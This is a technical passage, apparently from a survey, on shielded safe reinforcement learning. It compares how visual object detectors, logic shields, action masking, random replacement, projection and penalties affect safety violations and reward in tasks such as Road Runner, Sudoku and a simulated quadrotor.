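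A robot would also need more varied training pictures, because copies of one pedestrian don't show what other pedestrians look like. Hunt and colleagues monitored training with 5,000 further images, but the same pasting program generated them. A good score on these images is therefore little evidence of how well the system would handle unfamiliar shadows or a different model of car.

### Speed and heading

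A single image shows where a car is but not how fast it is going. For the three of VSRL's four tasks that involve continuous motion, Hunt and colleagues assume that separate sensors measure the agent's velocity and heading. They note that a system could infer both from images, but doing so magnifies small errors in position.

Suppose each position estimate may be wrong by 10 cm and the camera takes a picture every tenth of a second. The errors in two successive pictures can add up to 20 cm, so the calculated speed can be wrong by up to 2 m/s. The car in the stop-sign example, travelling at 6 m/s, needs 9.375 m to accelerate safely. If the system calculates a speed of 4 m/s, the test requires only 5.375 m, and the monitor permits acceleration when the car is 4 m too close. Averaging over more pictures reduces the error but introduces a delay.

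A speedometer avoids this problem for the agent's own speed but doesn't measure a hazard's speed, so the safety model may have to assume that the hazard moves at its maximum speed.

### Probabilities instead of positions

A detector with a threshold turns uncertain detections into a definite list of objects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) keeps the uncertainty by using neural predicates, which are networks that output the probability of a fact. For example, `0.8 :: obstc(front)` means there is an 80% probability of an obstacle in front. A logic program combines these facts with safety rules. If accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, accelerating here has a 72% chance of causing a crash.

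Stars, one of Yang and colleagues' test environments, is a grid world in which the agent collects stars and avoids fires. For each of the four neighbouring cells, the network outputs the probability that it contains a fire. The researchers trained such networks on 3,000 random images for each of their two grid games and 2,000 for a car-racing game, then stopped training them before reinforcement learning began. Each training image needs a label for every fact the network predicts. These labels are easy to produce when a program draws the images, but a person may have to label photographs.

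The networks were more than 99% accurate on 100 held-out images. This is a small test, since even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%. The agent reads its sensors at every step, and an episode of Stars can last 200 steps, so even a 1% error rate would produce about two wrong readings per sensor in a full-length episode.

A monitor like VSRL's needs definite facts, so it has to round a 40% chance of fire down to no fire. Yang and colleagues argue that this rounding harms safety even when the sensors are very accurate, but their results give the claim little support. They counted all violations during training and scaled the counts separately for each task. With noisy sensors, their method had 24.5% fewer violations than a version of VSRL that rounded readings from the same sensors. With perfect sensors, where there was nothing to round, it still had 25.7% fewer,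 so most of the advantage must come from something other than rounding, such as the way the policy learns.

Facts about neighbouring cells also describe very little of the scene. Looking $n$ steps ahead in the version of Pacman tested requires $2n(n+1)$ sensors, which is 4 for one step and 40 for four. Evaluating the logic program took 0.01 seconds with 4 sensors and 27 seconds with 40. In the car-racing game, the facts covered only whether there was grass in front, to the left or to the right, not speed. The VSRL version relied entirely on these facts and committed 18% more violations than unprotected PPO, even when every reading was correct.

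### Learning the symbols from violations

The grounding maps described so far need pictures or labelled scenes before the agent starts learning. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the map while the agent learns its task. In Visual Sudoku, one of their tasks, the agent sees an image of a board with handwritten digits and fills in one cell at a time, without repeating a number in any row or column.

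The symbolic state is a list of statements that are either true or false, such as "the top-left cell contains a 1". A 5-by-5 board has 125 of these statements. The designer supplies the rules of the game and a precondition for each action. For example, writing a 1 in a cell requires that its row and column contain no 1. The designer doesn't supply information about what a 1 looks like.

The system first compiles the rules into a logical circuit of AND and OR gates that outputs "false" for every combination of statements that breaks a rule. A 2-by-2 board has 8 statements, which give 256 combinations, but only 35 of these describe a legal board, including boards with empty cells. A neural network then reads the image and sets weights on the inputs to the OR gates. The probability of a legal board is the product of the weights along its path through the circuit. Illegal boards have zero probability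 whatever the weights are. An ordinary network with a separate output for each statement could give the same cell a 70% chance of containing a 1 and a 60% chance of containing a 2.

Training requires one label $y$ per move. It is 1 if the boards before and after the move both obey the rules, and 0 otherwise. An automatic check or previously labelled data can provide it. The estimated probability that action $a$ was permitted on the board in image $s$ is the total probability of all legal boards $m$ that satisfy the action's precondition $\varphi_a$:

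$$\hat P(a \mid s) = \sum_{m \,\models\, \varphi_a} \Pr(m \mid s)$$

The loss compares this estimate with the label:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log \hat P(a \mid s) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\hat P(a \mid s)\big)\big]$$

If the agent writes a 1 in the top-left cell of a legal 2-by-2 board and the label is 0, there must already have been a 1 in the top-right or bottom-left cell. If the network gave a 70% probability to boards with no 1 in either cell, the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. Training then shifts probability towards boards with a 1 in at least one of them. The label doesn't show which cell has the 1, but the results of many other moves gradually narrow it down, and the network learns to associate a certain shape with the number 1.

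To choose an action, the system first finds the most likely board:

$$\hat m = \arg\max_m \Pr(m \mid s)$$

The system then removes every action whose precondition fails on that board. The search is fast because its running time is proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of statements and rules, but the system compiles it only once.

Using only the most likely board discards some of what the network has learned. Suppose the network assigns a 40% probability to a board on which writing a 1 is legal, and 35% and 25% to two boards on which it isn't. The system permits the move despite a 60% chance that it breaks the rules. The circuit also can't represent anything its rules exclude. If the designer of a road model assumes there is never more than one coyote, the system can't register a second one, even if it is clearly visible in the image.

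Han and colleagues tested the method on 16 tasks in four domains, with five training runs for each. Only Visual Sudoku used images. The other domains were ordinary Sudoku, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and colouring the nodes of a graph so that neighbours differ. The violation rate was the share of episodes with at least one forbidden action. For Han and colleagues' method, it was 6.1%, 1.0%, 0.6% and 2.5% on Visual Sudoku boards from 2-by-2 to 5-by-5. For plain PPO, it was 60% on the smallest board and almost 100% on the others. Yang and colleagues' method had rates between 16% and 54%. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary network, performance became highly unstable.

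On the largest puzzle, reading the 5-by-5 board from an image lowered the final reward to 0.8, from 2.7 when the agent received the board as a list of numbers.

The method can't avoid violations during training because it learns from them. If every move were legal, every label would be 1, and the network could minimise its loss by predicting that all actions are permitted. Violations were most frequent early in training, when the network had trained on few examples. Mistakes in Sudoku are harmless, but for a robot, examples of violations would need to come from a simulator or records of past accidents.

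The method learns a lot from each violation. After training on a single forbidden move, it lowered the probability of four related moves, while PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes violations, lowered only the probability of the forbidden move.

### Measured accuracy in Atari games

Atari games can be used to measure how well a program finds objects. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) extracts objects in two ways. One method looks for known colours in expected places. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the score are the same orange, so the program distinguishes them by position. The other method decodes the 128 bytes of memory where the emulated console stores the game's state, without using the image, and is about 50 times faster.

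Delfosse and colleagues compared memory decoding with SPACE and SPOC, two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels. The F1 score, where 100 is perfect, combines precision (the share of detected objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that are detected).

| Game | Memory decoding | SPOC | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 99.3 | 40.2 | 3.6 |
| Space Invaders | 96.9 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
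| Riverraid | 95.7 | 76.6 | 45.0 |
| Pong | 94.3 | 87.4 | 10.7 |
| Carnival | 93.7 | 90.6 | 48.6 |
| Boxing | 90.1 | 70.5 | 24.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 87.4 | 90.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 93.9 | 77.3 | 31.5 |

The networks did badly in some games partly because Atari objects consist of very few pixels. Memory decoding scored lower in Ms. Pac-Man because the ghosts blink, and the memory still contains their positions in frames where the screen doesn't show them. The colour-based program used as the reference misses these ghosts, so each one counts as a false detection. For a safety monitor, the memory is more useful, because an invisible ghost can still catch the player and a detector that reads each frame separately would miss it. Neither method extracts the maze walls.

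*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that the software provides object positions alongside the pixels, which removes the need to extract them from images. A robot has no such source of exact positions, but they are useful for testing. Researchers could compare a detector's output with the true positions at every step, or delete a hazard from the symbolic state and count the resulting violations.

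### Objects and facts without labelled examples

Newer methods for discovering objects without labels often use slot attention, in which a fixed number of "slots" compete for parts of the image until each one represents an object. According to *LinSlot* (2026), earlier methods based on spatial attention, which include SPACE, have difficulty finding partly hidden objects. Slots are unnamed, so an engineer still has to match them to the "car" or "hazard" in the safety model.

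Common accuracy scores can also hide the mistakes that matter most for safety. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) points out that scores calculated pixel by pixel favour large objects. If a car covers 10,000 pixels and a child covers 200, a method could miss the child completely and still score well, because the child accounts for less than 2% of the object pixels.

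Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can supply named facts without training on the task. *ViPlan* (2025) tests them on stacked blocks and household scenes by asking whether individual facts are true. Some models were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing when asked whether a block was clear, meaning that nothing was on top of it. In the household scenes, even the best models were less than 90% accurate on whether objects were next to each other, open or reachable. They did better on more sharply defined facts, such as whether the robot was holding an object. The models included Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3-VL 32B, and current ones may well be more accurate.

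Many safety rules depend on nearness and reachability, and errors accumulate when a rule uses several facts. If a model reads each fact correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would read ten facts without error only about 35% of the time.

### When an object is missing

VSRL checks its rule against every hazard in the detector's list. If the list is empty, the monitor permits every action. In the Road Runner example, the monitor removes "right" because the coyote is 30 units to the right. If a detector like VSRL's gave the coyote a probability of 0.49, just below the threshold, the symbolic state would not include the coyote and the monitor would permit "right".

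A more accurate detector doesn't help with a hazard that the safety model leaves out. If a new level added falling rocks, a monitor written for the car and the coyote would have no variable for them and would let the bird walk under them. The policy could still learn to avoid the rocks because they appear in the image, but only by trial and error, which would involve being hit.

A false detection, such as a coyote that isn't there, makes the monitor block safe moves, which reduces reward and can even produce a stuck state. Lowering the detection threshold leads to fewer missed hazards but more false detections. This tradeoff is often worthwhile when a missed hazard means a collision. VSRL's safety theorem does not address it, because the theorem assumes that the detector finds every safety-relevant object to within a fixed distance of its true position.

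## How the test is enforced while the policy learns

When the monitor rejects a proposed action, the system has to do something else, and the agent has to learn from the result. Any method that carries out only permitted actions is as safe as the monitor, but these methods differ in how much reward the agent earns during training and whether it ever stops proposing actions the monitor rejects.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into three groups. Action replacement substitutes a permitted action for a rejected one. Action masking removes the rejected actions before the policy draws one. Action projection moves a rejected continuous action, such as an acceleration, to the nearest permitted value. Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shields instead make each action more or less likely according to its estimated probability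 of being safe.

### Replacing a rejected action

VSRL uses replacement. Hunt and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the image $s_t$, the proposed action $a_t$, the object detector $\psi$ and the monitor $\varphi$, and it has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the image to get the symbolic state $\psi(s_t)$.
2. Evaluate the monitor, $\varphi(\psi(s_t), a_t)$.
3. If the result is false, replace $a_t$ with an action drawn uniformly at random from those the monitor permits.
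4. Carry out $a_t$ and return the next image and the reward.

The learning algorithm outputs an action and receives an image and a reward, just as it would without a shield, and it receives no signal when the shield substitutes a different action. The procedure can therefore be combined with any deep reinforcement learning algorithm, although Hunt and colleagues used only PPO.

In effect, the agent learns in a refined environment, where every action it can attempt has a permitted effect. Let $A_\varphi(s)$ be the set of permitted actions in state $s$ and $|A_\varphi(s)|$ their number. The original transition function $T$ becomes

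$$T'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{|A_\varphi(s)|}\displaystyle\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} T(s,a',s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the reward function $R$ becomes

$$R'(s,a) = \begin{cases} R(s,a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{|A_\varphi(s)|}\displaystyle\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} R(s,a') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\varphi(s,a)$ includes reading the symbolic state from the image. A permitted action works as before. If an action is rejected, the agent carries out a randomly drawn permitted action instead, so a rejected action has the average effect of the permitted ones. The learner can then maximise reward without tracking a separate constraint. Hunt and colleagues prove that policies that were already safe keep their expected reward. Learning may also be faster, because the agent can no longer reach some of the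 original states.

Suppose a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.1. The monitor rejects acceleration. Coasting pays a reward of 1, braking pays 0, and the episode ends after one action. Random replacement splits the 0.6 equally between coasting and braking, while masking divides it in proportion to the policy's existing preferences:

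| | Accelerate | Coast | Brake | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's proposals | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| After random replacement | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After masking | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Under random replacement, an attempt to accelerate earns 0.5 on average, because it leads to coasting half the time. The policy earns 0.6 on average, so attempting to accelerate is slightly worse than average, braking is much worse and coasting is better. A policy-gradient update makes coasting more probable and the other two attempts less probable. The agent gradually stops proposing acceleration, even though it has never accelerated.

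A fixed substitute can stop the agent from learning this. If the shield always replaces acceleration with coasting, proposing acceleration earns 1, the same as proposing coasting, so the agent can keep proposing it without losing reward. In the VSRL preprint, Hunt and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the substitute at random. They expect the agent to avoid rejected actions because the results vary more. But variation alone does not deter an agent that maximises average return. In the example, the agent is deterred because the random substitute earns less on average than the best permitted action. A fixed substitute that always braked would discourage acceleration even more strongly, because the attempt would earn nothing.

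Random replacement also fails to discourage a rejected action when only one permitted action remains. In Fulton and colleagues' example, a car approaching a stop sign can only accelerate or brake. At 6 m/s and 7 m from the sign, the monitor rejects acceleration, so the random substitute is always braking. Proposing either action has the same result, so the policy gets no signal to learn to brake when braking is essential.

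Other systems choose the substitute differently. In the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues, as Krasowski and colleagues describe it, the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Another method samples alternatives close to the rejected action and picks the nearest safe one. Many systems hand over to a fail-safe controller, such as an emergency brake, which may be the only practical option when there isn't time to work out the full set of permitted actions. Sampling uniformly from a complicated continuous set is also difficult, but VSRL avoided this problem because the permitted sets in its tasks were simple.

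### Masking before the draw

For a list of separate actions, masking sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Here $\varphi$ counts as 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a rejected one. Pranger and Könighofer supply their shields in this form.

In the example, masking earns more than random replacement from the start because it preserves the policy's preference for coasting over braking. But it teaches the policy less about acceleration. A policy network usually calculates a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. When the update takes the mask into account, it raises the score for coasting and lowers the score for braking by the same amount, but leaves the score for acceleration unchanged. By the time the masked policy coasts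 99% of the time, the same network without its mask would still accelerate about 26% of the time. (This assumes separate scores for each state. In a real network, learning in other states would also affect them.)

Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, must apply the mask both when it chooses an action and when it estimates future value from the next state. Without the mask in the second step, the agent may value a state highly because of an action it will never be able to take. In Q-learning, replacing a rejected action can have the same result as masking. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a rejected action with the permitted action that has the highest estimated value, which is also what a masked Q-learner would choose.

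Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of actions down to the permitted range. If a car can steer from −30° to 30° but only −10° to 10° is permitted, a request for 15° becomes 5°, and a request for 6° becomes 2° even though 6° was already permitted. Their formula also requires both ranges to have the same centre. If −10° to 30° were permitted, the car could use only −10° to 10°, so it could not make a sharp right turn that might be safe.

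### Moving to the nearest permitted action

Projection changes a rejected action as little as possible:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1$$

Suppose the policy can choose any acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s² for the car at the stop sign, and chooses again every half second. The car is travelling at 6 m/s and is 9 m from the sign. For this case, Hunt and colleagues replace the fixed value $A$ in the stop-sign test with the chosen acceleration $a$. Without their allowance for position errors, the highest acceleration that passes is about 1.62 m/s². If the policy outputs 2, projection changes it to 1.62. Random replacement would draw a value between −4 and 1.62, so on average the car would brake at about 1.2 m/s².

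Projection therefore stays much closer to the action the policy requested, but it has a weakness that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. Requests for 1.7 and 2 m/s² both become 1.62 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 1.7 was almost acceptable and 2 was not.

Building the projection into the policy network doesn't fully solve this. Researchers often make it a differentiable last layer, which lets the learning algorithm calculate how a small change in the request would change the executed action. At a request of 2 m/s², a small change would have no effect on the executed action, so the policy receives no learning signal. If the action also included steering, the algorithm could still learn from changes along the boundary of the permitted set, but not from changes directly towards or away from it. *Safe Reinforcement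 Learning using Action Projection* notes that the remedies differ depending on whether the projection belongs to the environment or to the policy.

A projection also needs constraints that a computer can solve at every step. One common approach uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger and limits how quickly that margin can shrink. Another uses model predictive control, which searches for a sequence of actions leading to a region where the system can remain safe, then carries out only the first action. If the search fails, the system continues with its previous plan. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make a projection problem unsolvable, and that repeated projection onto the boundary could leave very few permitted actions at the next step.

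### Weighting actions by their probability of safety

Replacement, masking and projection all start from a yes-or-no answer. Yang and colleagues start from the probability $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$ that an action is safe, and use it to adjust the policy:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s), \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)$$

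Actions that are safer than the policy's average become more probable, and the others become less probable. In Yang and colleagues' example, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle in front and accelerating has a 72% chance of causing a crash, so accelerating has a 28% chance of being safe.

Suppose the car whose policy accelerates with probability 0.6 has this 0.28 chance of staying safe if it accelerates, and coasting and braking are completely safe. The policy's average safety is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 = 0.568. The new probability of accelerating is 0.6 × 0.28 / 0.568, or about 0.30. The probability of coasting rises to 0.53 and that of braking to 0.18. The risk of a crash at this step falls from 43% to 21%.

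So the adjusted policy is safer, but it still takes a considerable risk. Yang and colleagues prove that the adjustment always makes a policy safer unless the policy is already as safe as this method can make it. A monitor that treated the 80% reading as a definite obstacle would block acceleration completely. If the reading were 40%, the monitor would round it down to no obstacle and leave a 22% risk of a crash, while reweighting would reduce the risk to about 18%. The formula enforces a hard constraint only if every unsafe action has a safety probability of exactly zero. If every other action also has a safety probability of one, the result is the same as masking.

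Because the agent still carries out some unsafe actions, it may find that they pay well and learn to prefer them. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss:

$$L^s = -\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

It is zero for a completely safe policy and grows as safety falls. For the adjusted policy in the example, it is −log 0.79, or about 0.24. The full update combines reward and safety:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;-\;\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L^s(s_t)\Big]$$

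Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\Psi_t$ is an estimate of the return after the action, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of safety. The first term makes rewarding actions more probable under the adjusted policy, and the second makes the adjusted policy safer. The logic program calculates the safety of every available action, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

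Yang and colleagues tested this on Stars, Pacman and Car Racing, with two configurations of each, five training runs and 600,000 steps per run. Their method committed about a quarter fewer violations than their version of VSRL. Compared with PPO, it committed 51.3% fewer with noisy sensors and 50.2% fewer with perfect ones. With noisy sensors, its return was 4.5% higher than PPO's and 6.5% higher than VSRL's.

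The researchers chose the $\alpha$ that gave the fewest violations in each domain. This gave their method some advantage over VSRL, which had no such setting to adjust. Both parts of the update helped reduce violations. With noisy sensors, the full method had 15.5% fewer violations than a version without the safety loss and 25.5% fewer than a version with only the safety loss.

Halving PPO's violations is a large improvement, but still far from the zero that a hard constraint requires. In Pacman, extending the safety program to look two steps ahead instead of one reduced normalised violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and a third step reduced them to 0.57. However, the logical circuit compiled from the program grew from 116 elements for one step to 8,246 for three and 373,676 for four. Yang and colleagues report no return or violation figures for four steps. A proof in differential dynamic logic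 avoids this growth because its single test covers any number of future steps.

Reweighting requires safety probabilities, either supplied by a person or learned. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also shields the policy's whole distribution of actions, but it uses a learned estimate of future safety costs. The agent carries a risk budget as part of its state, and the shield keeps the expected cost within a limit. During training, that limit depends on how accurate the learned estimate is, so the guarantee is weakest when the agent has little experience.

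### Which action the algorithm learns from

Yang and colleagues also argue that shields based on rejection can miss the best safe policy even when their safety information is perfect. The problem they identify is a mismatch between the policy that acts and the policy that learns. The agent draws its actions from the masked policy $\pi^+$, but the algorithm updates the network as though they came from the original policy $\pi$:

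$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Algorithms that learn about one policy from the actions of another normally require the acting policy to try every action the other might take. A shield breaks this condition by design, because it keeps the acting policy from trying the actions it rejects.

The mismatch can make an update favor the worse action. Suppose the reward is 1 for coasting and 0.9 for braking, and the network assigns a probability of 90% to accelerating, 9% to braking and 1% to coasting. With acceleration masked, the car brakes 90% of the time and coasts 10%. A correct update would make coasting more likely. Averaged over many attempts, the mismatched update raises the network's score for braking by 0.73 times the learning rate, and its score for coasting by only 0.09 times. The car therefore becomes more likely to brake,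 mainly because it already brakes so often.

Subtracting the masked policy's average return from $\Psi_t$ removes this error, because the mismatched and correct updates then have the same average. PPO normally subtracts a learned estimate of the average return, which should remove much of the error, but an inaccurate estimate early in training would leave some.

VSRL avoids the mismatch differently, by moving the substitution into the environment. Hunt and colleagues did this because they were concerned that drawing from a rescaled policy might interfere with training. If the policy proposes acceleration and the shield brakes, PPO records acceleration, the action the policy actually chose, and the reward that followed. In the refined environment, the braking is part of what acceleration does. Ordinary on-policy learning, which updates a policy from its own recent actions, therefore applies.

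The same reasoning appears in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds a shielded version of a finite decision process whose safety-relevant behaviour is known. Finding the best safe policy then reduces to finding the best policy in the shielded process, and any reinforcement learning algorithm, including PPO, can be used for this.

Yang and colleagues' criticism therefore holds for systems that sample from a masked policy but update the unmasked one. It doesn't apply to VSRL's Algorithm 1, or to masking that also uses the rescaled probabilities in the update. However, the baseline that Yang and colleagues call VSRL keeps sampling from the policy until the shield accepts an action. This produces the masked distribution that Hunt and colleagues had tried to avoid, so the 25% difference in violations is weak evidence of how Algorithm 1 would have performed.

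Their experiments suggest that the mismatch matters. With perfect sensors, their method without the safety loss had roughly 17% fewer violations than the VSRL baseline, judging by the percentages they report. It differed from the baseline mainly in learning through the shield. Part of the gap may come from VSRL's poor result in Car Racing.

Yang and colleagues go too far when they say their method is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy. The policy gradient theorem, which they cite, shows that the update points towards higher return. With a neural network, following the update generally leads at best to a policy that small changes can't improve, even though a much better one may exist.

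An algorithm can also record the action that the agent carried out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the critic, the part of a learner that estimates how good actions are. This differs from VSRL, but each approach is consistent by itself. A critic that learns from executed actions estimates what those actions do in the original environment, while VSRL estimates what happens after an attempted action in the refined environment. Problems arise when an on-policy algorithm treats the shield's choice as though the policy had made it.

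### A comparison on a simulated quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor task. The study used five algorithm settings: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, TD3, SAC and DQN. The last three are off-policy, meaning they can learn from actions that a different policy chose. The researchers trained each configuration ten times, and all the shields used the same set of safe states. The agents received exact measurements, not images.

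No shielded agent left the safe set, while the unshielded algorithms did during training. Averaged over the five settings, random replacement earned the most reward during training and intervened least. The table gives results after training for three of the settings on the quadrotor, each from 30 test episodes. Rewards nearer zero are better. The percentages are the share of steps at which the shield changed the action. "Penalty" means the agent lost reward during training for proposing a rejected action.

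| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Fail-safe replacement with penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
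| Projection with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |

The best method depends on the algorithm. Masking did best with TD3 but worst of the shielded methods with continuous PPO. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. For example, adding the penalty to random replacement with continuous PPO improved the mean by 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The evidence for preferring replacement in general is modest, and the advantage may not extend to other tasks. Krasowski and colleagues mention a study of energy management in which a fail-safe controller did better than random replacement.

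Learning from the executed action was clearly a mistake with PPO. When the researchers credited the shield's random substitute to the policy, the shield still had to intervene at 86% of steps with continuous actions and 82% with discrete ones. When they credited the proposed action, as VSRL does, it intervened at 23% and 2%. Learning from the executed action worked much better with TD3, where the shield intervened at 7% of steps, compared with 12% for the proposed action. The argument about mismatched policies implies this difference, since TD3 doesn't assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions.

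The results also partly support Hunt and colleagues' preference for random substitutes. With discrete PPO, the shield intervened at 41% of steps when it used a fail-safe controller and 2% when it chose a substitute at random. With SAC, it intervened at 17% and 5% of steps, respectively. With TD3, however, the fail-safe controller led to fewer interventions. The fail-safe action depends on the quadrotor's state and may be better or worse than a random choice, so its effect on learning varies.

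The methods also differ in how much work they require. Masking a list of actions requires checking each one, while fail-safe replacement needs only a check on the proposed action and one known safe alternative. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has suitable constraints, because it was complicated to implement and needed more interventions.

### Penalties for proposing rejected actions

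A penalty should discourage the agent from proposing actions that the shield would replace. In the one-step example, when coasting always replaces acceleration, both proposals earn 1 without a penalty. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the return from proposing acceleration to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to propose coasting directly. The penalty works the same way when braking is the only permitted action. It carries less risk than a penalty for crashes because the shield blocks the dangerous action before the agent is penalized.

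In the quadrotor experiments, penalties gave the highest reward on average and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. They had the largest effects with discrete PPO, cutting interventions from 46% to 2% for projection and from 41% to 1% for fail-safe replacement. They made little difference with TD3. By contrast, penalties lowered performance when Fulton and colleagues added them to FOSSIL.

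In theory, a penalty needn't reduce the best reward an agent can earn, provided the agent can tell from its observations which actions the monitor will reject. Instead of sometimes proposing rejected actions, a policy can propose the permitted substitutes with the same probabilities. It then behaves identically and incurs no penalty. The quadrotor agents had exact measurements of their position and speed, but FOSSIL's policy had to learn from images, while a separate template matcher determined which proposals to penalise. If the policy couldn't reliably predict which proposals would be penalised, it might have learned to avoid useful actions or whole areas of the screen.

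The tasks also differ. A quadrotor earns reward by staying near a target position, which also keeps it well inside the safe set, so reward and penalty encourage similar behaviour. In Road Runner, valuable bird seed may lie close to the coyote, and moves towards it are the most likely to incur a penalty. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately, and Fulton and colleagues give their results only as curves.

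The size of the penalty may also matter. Yang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 5 for their safety loss, which has a similar purpose. Return and violations were generally best between 0.1 and 1, and larger values made both worse. An engineer adding a penalty to a shield could therefore start with a small one and check whether the shield intervenes less often. A poor choice would reduce reward and lengthen training, but the shield would still block the same actions.

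### Running the policy without its shield

If a trained policy no longer proposed actions that the shield would reject, an engineer might want to remove the shield, for example to save computing time on a small robot. But neither replacement nor masking ensures that the policy will stop proposing such actions. The stop-sign agent can learn to rely on the shield for braking, and a masked policy may still give a high score to an action that the mask has always blocked.

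Krasowski and colleagues left the shields on when they tested their trained agents, so the intervention rates are only indirect evidence of how the agents would behave unshielded. Projection still changed about half of the SAC agents' actions, so those agents would clearly be unsuitable for use without a shield. The intervention rate for discrete PPO with random replacement and a penalty rounded to zero, so that agent would probably have managed without a shield in most of the test episodes, though thirty episodes can't rule out rare mistakes. The discrete PPO agent trained without a shield also had a violation rate of zero in these tests and earned the same reward, so shielded training did not produce a measurably better final policy in this case.

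Removing the shield also changes which situations the policy encounters. During training, the shield kept the quadrotor inside the safe set, so the policy was not trained to recover from states outside it. Without the shield, a single bad action could take the quadrotor into states where the policy's behaviour is largely arbitrary, making further mistakes more likely.

Recent work tends to keep the shield for deployment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a policy may violate safety rules on a real robot because the simulator differed from reality, or because its training included no hard constraints. However, the shield's fallback action can be safe but inefficient. Most shields of this kind also intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and by then it may be too late to avoid the danger efficiently. A policy trained to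 avoid rejected actions will cause fewer of these late interventions, so the training is worthwhile even if the shield is never removed.

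## Which objectives the policy can still optimise

To be useful, a monitor has to leave the agent enough actions to earn reward. A monitor that permitted only braking would keep a car safe, but the car would never reach its destination. Hunt and colleagues prove that the way VSRL replaces rejected actions loses no reward beyond what the monitor rules out. How much reward the monitor rules out depends on how the reward relates to the safety rule. The proof doesn't show whether a learner will find the best of the remaining policies.

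### Matching policies in two environments

The proof compares the original environment $E$ with the refined environment $E'$, where attempting a rejected action has the average effect of the permitted ones. Hunt and colleagues call a policy safe if it never chooses an action that the monitor $\varphi$ rejects:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

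This definition refers only to the monitor, so "permitted" is a more accurate word for such a policy than "safe".

Every permitted policy has the same transitions and rewards in both environments. The refinement changes only what happens after a rejected action, and a permitted policy never attempts one.

The proof also needs a match in the other direction. A policy $\pi'$ in $E'$ may attempt rejected actions all the time. It still has a permitted counterpart $g(\pi')$ in $E$, which divides the probability of the rejected actions equally among the permitted ones:

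$$g(\pi')(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi'(a \mid s) + \dfrac{1}{|A_\varphi(s)|}\displaystyle\sum_{a' \notin A_\varphi(s)} \pi'(a' \mid s) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

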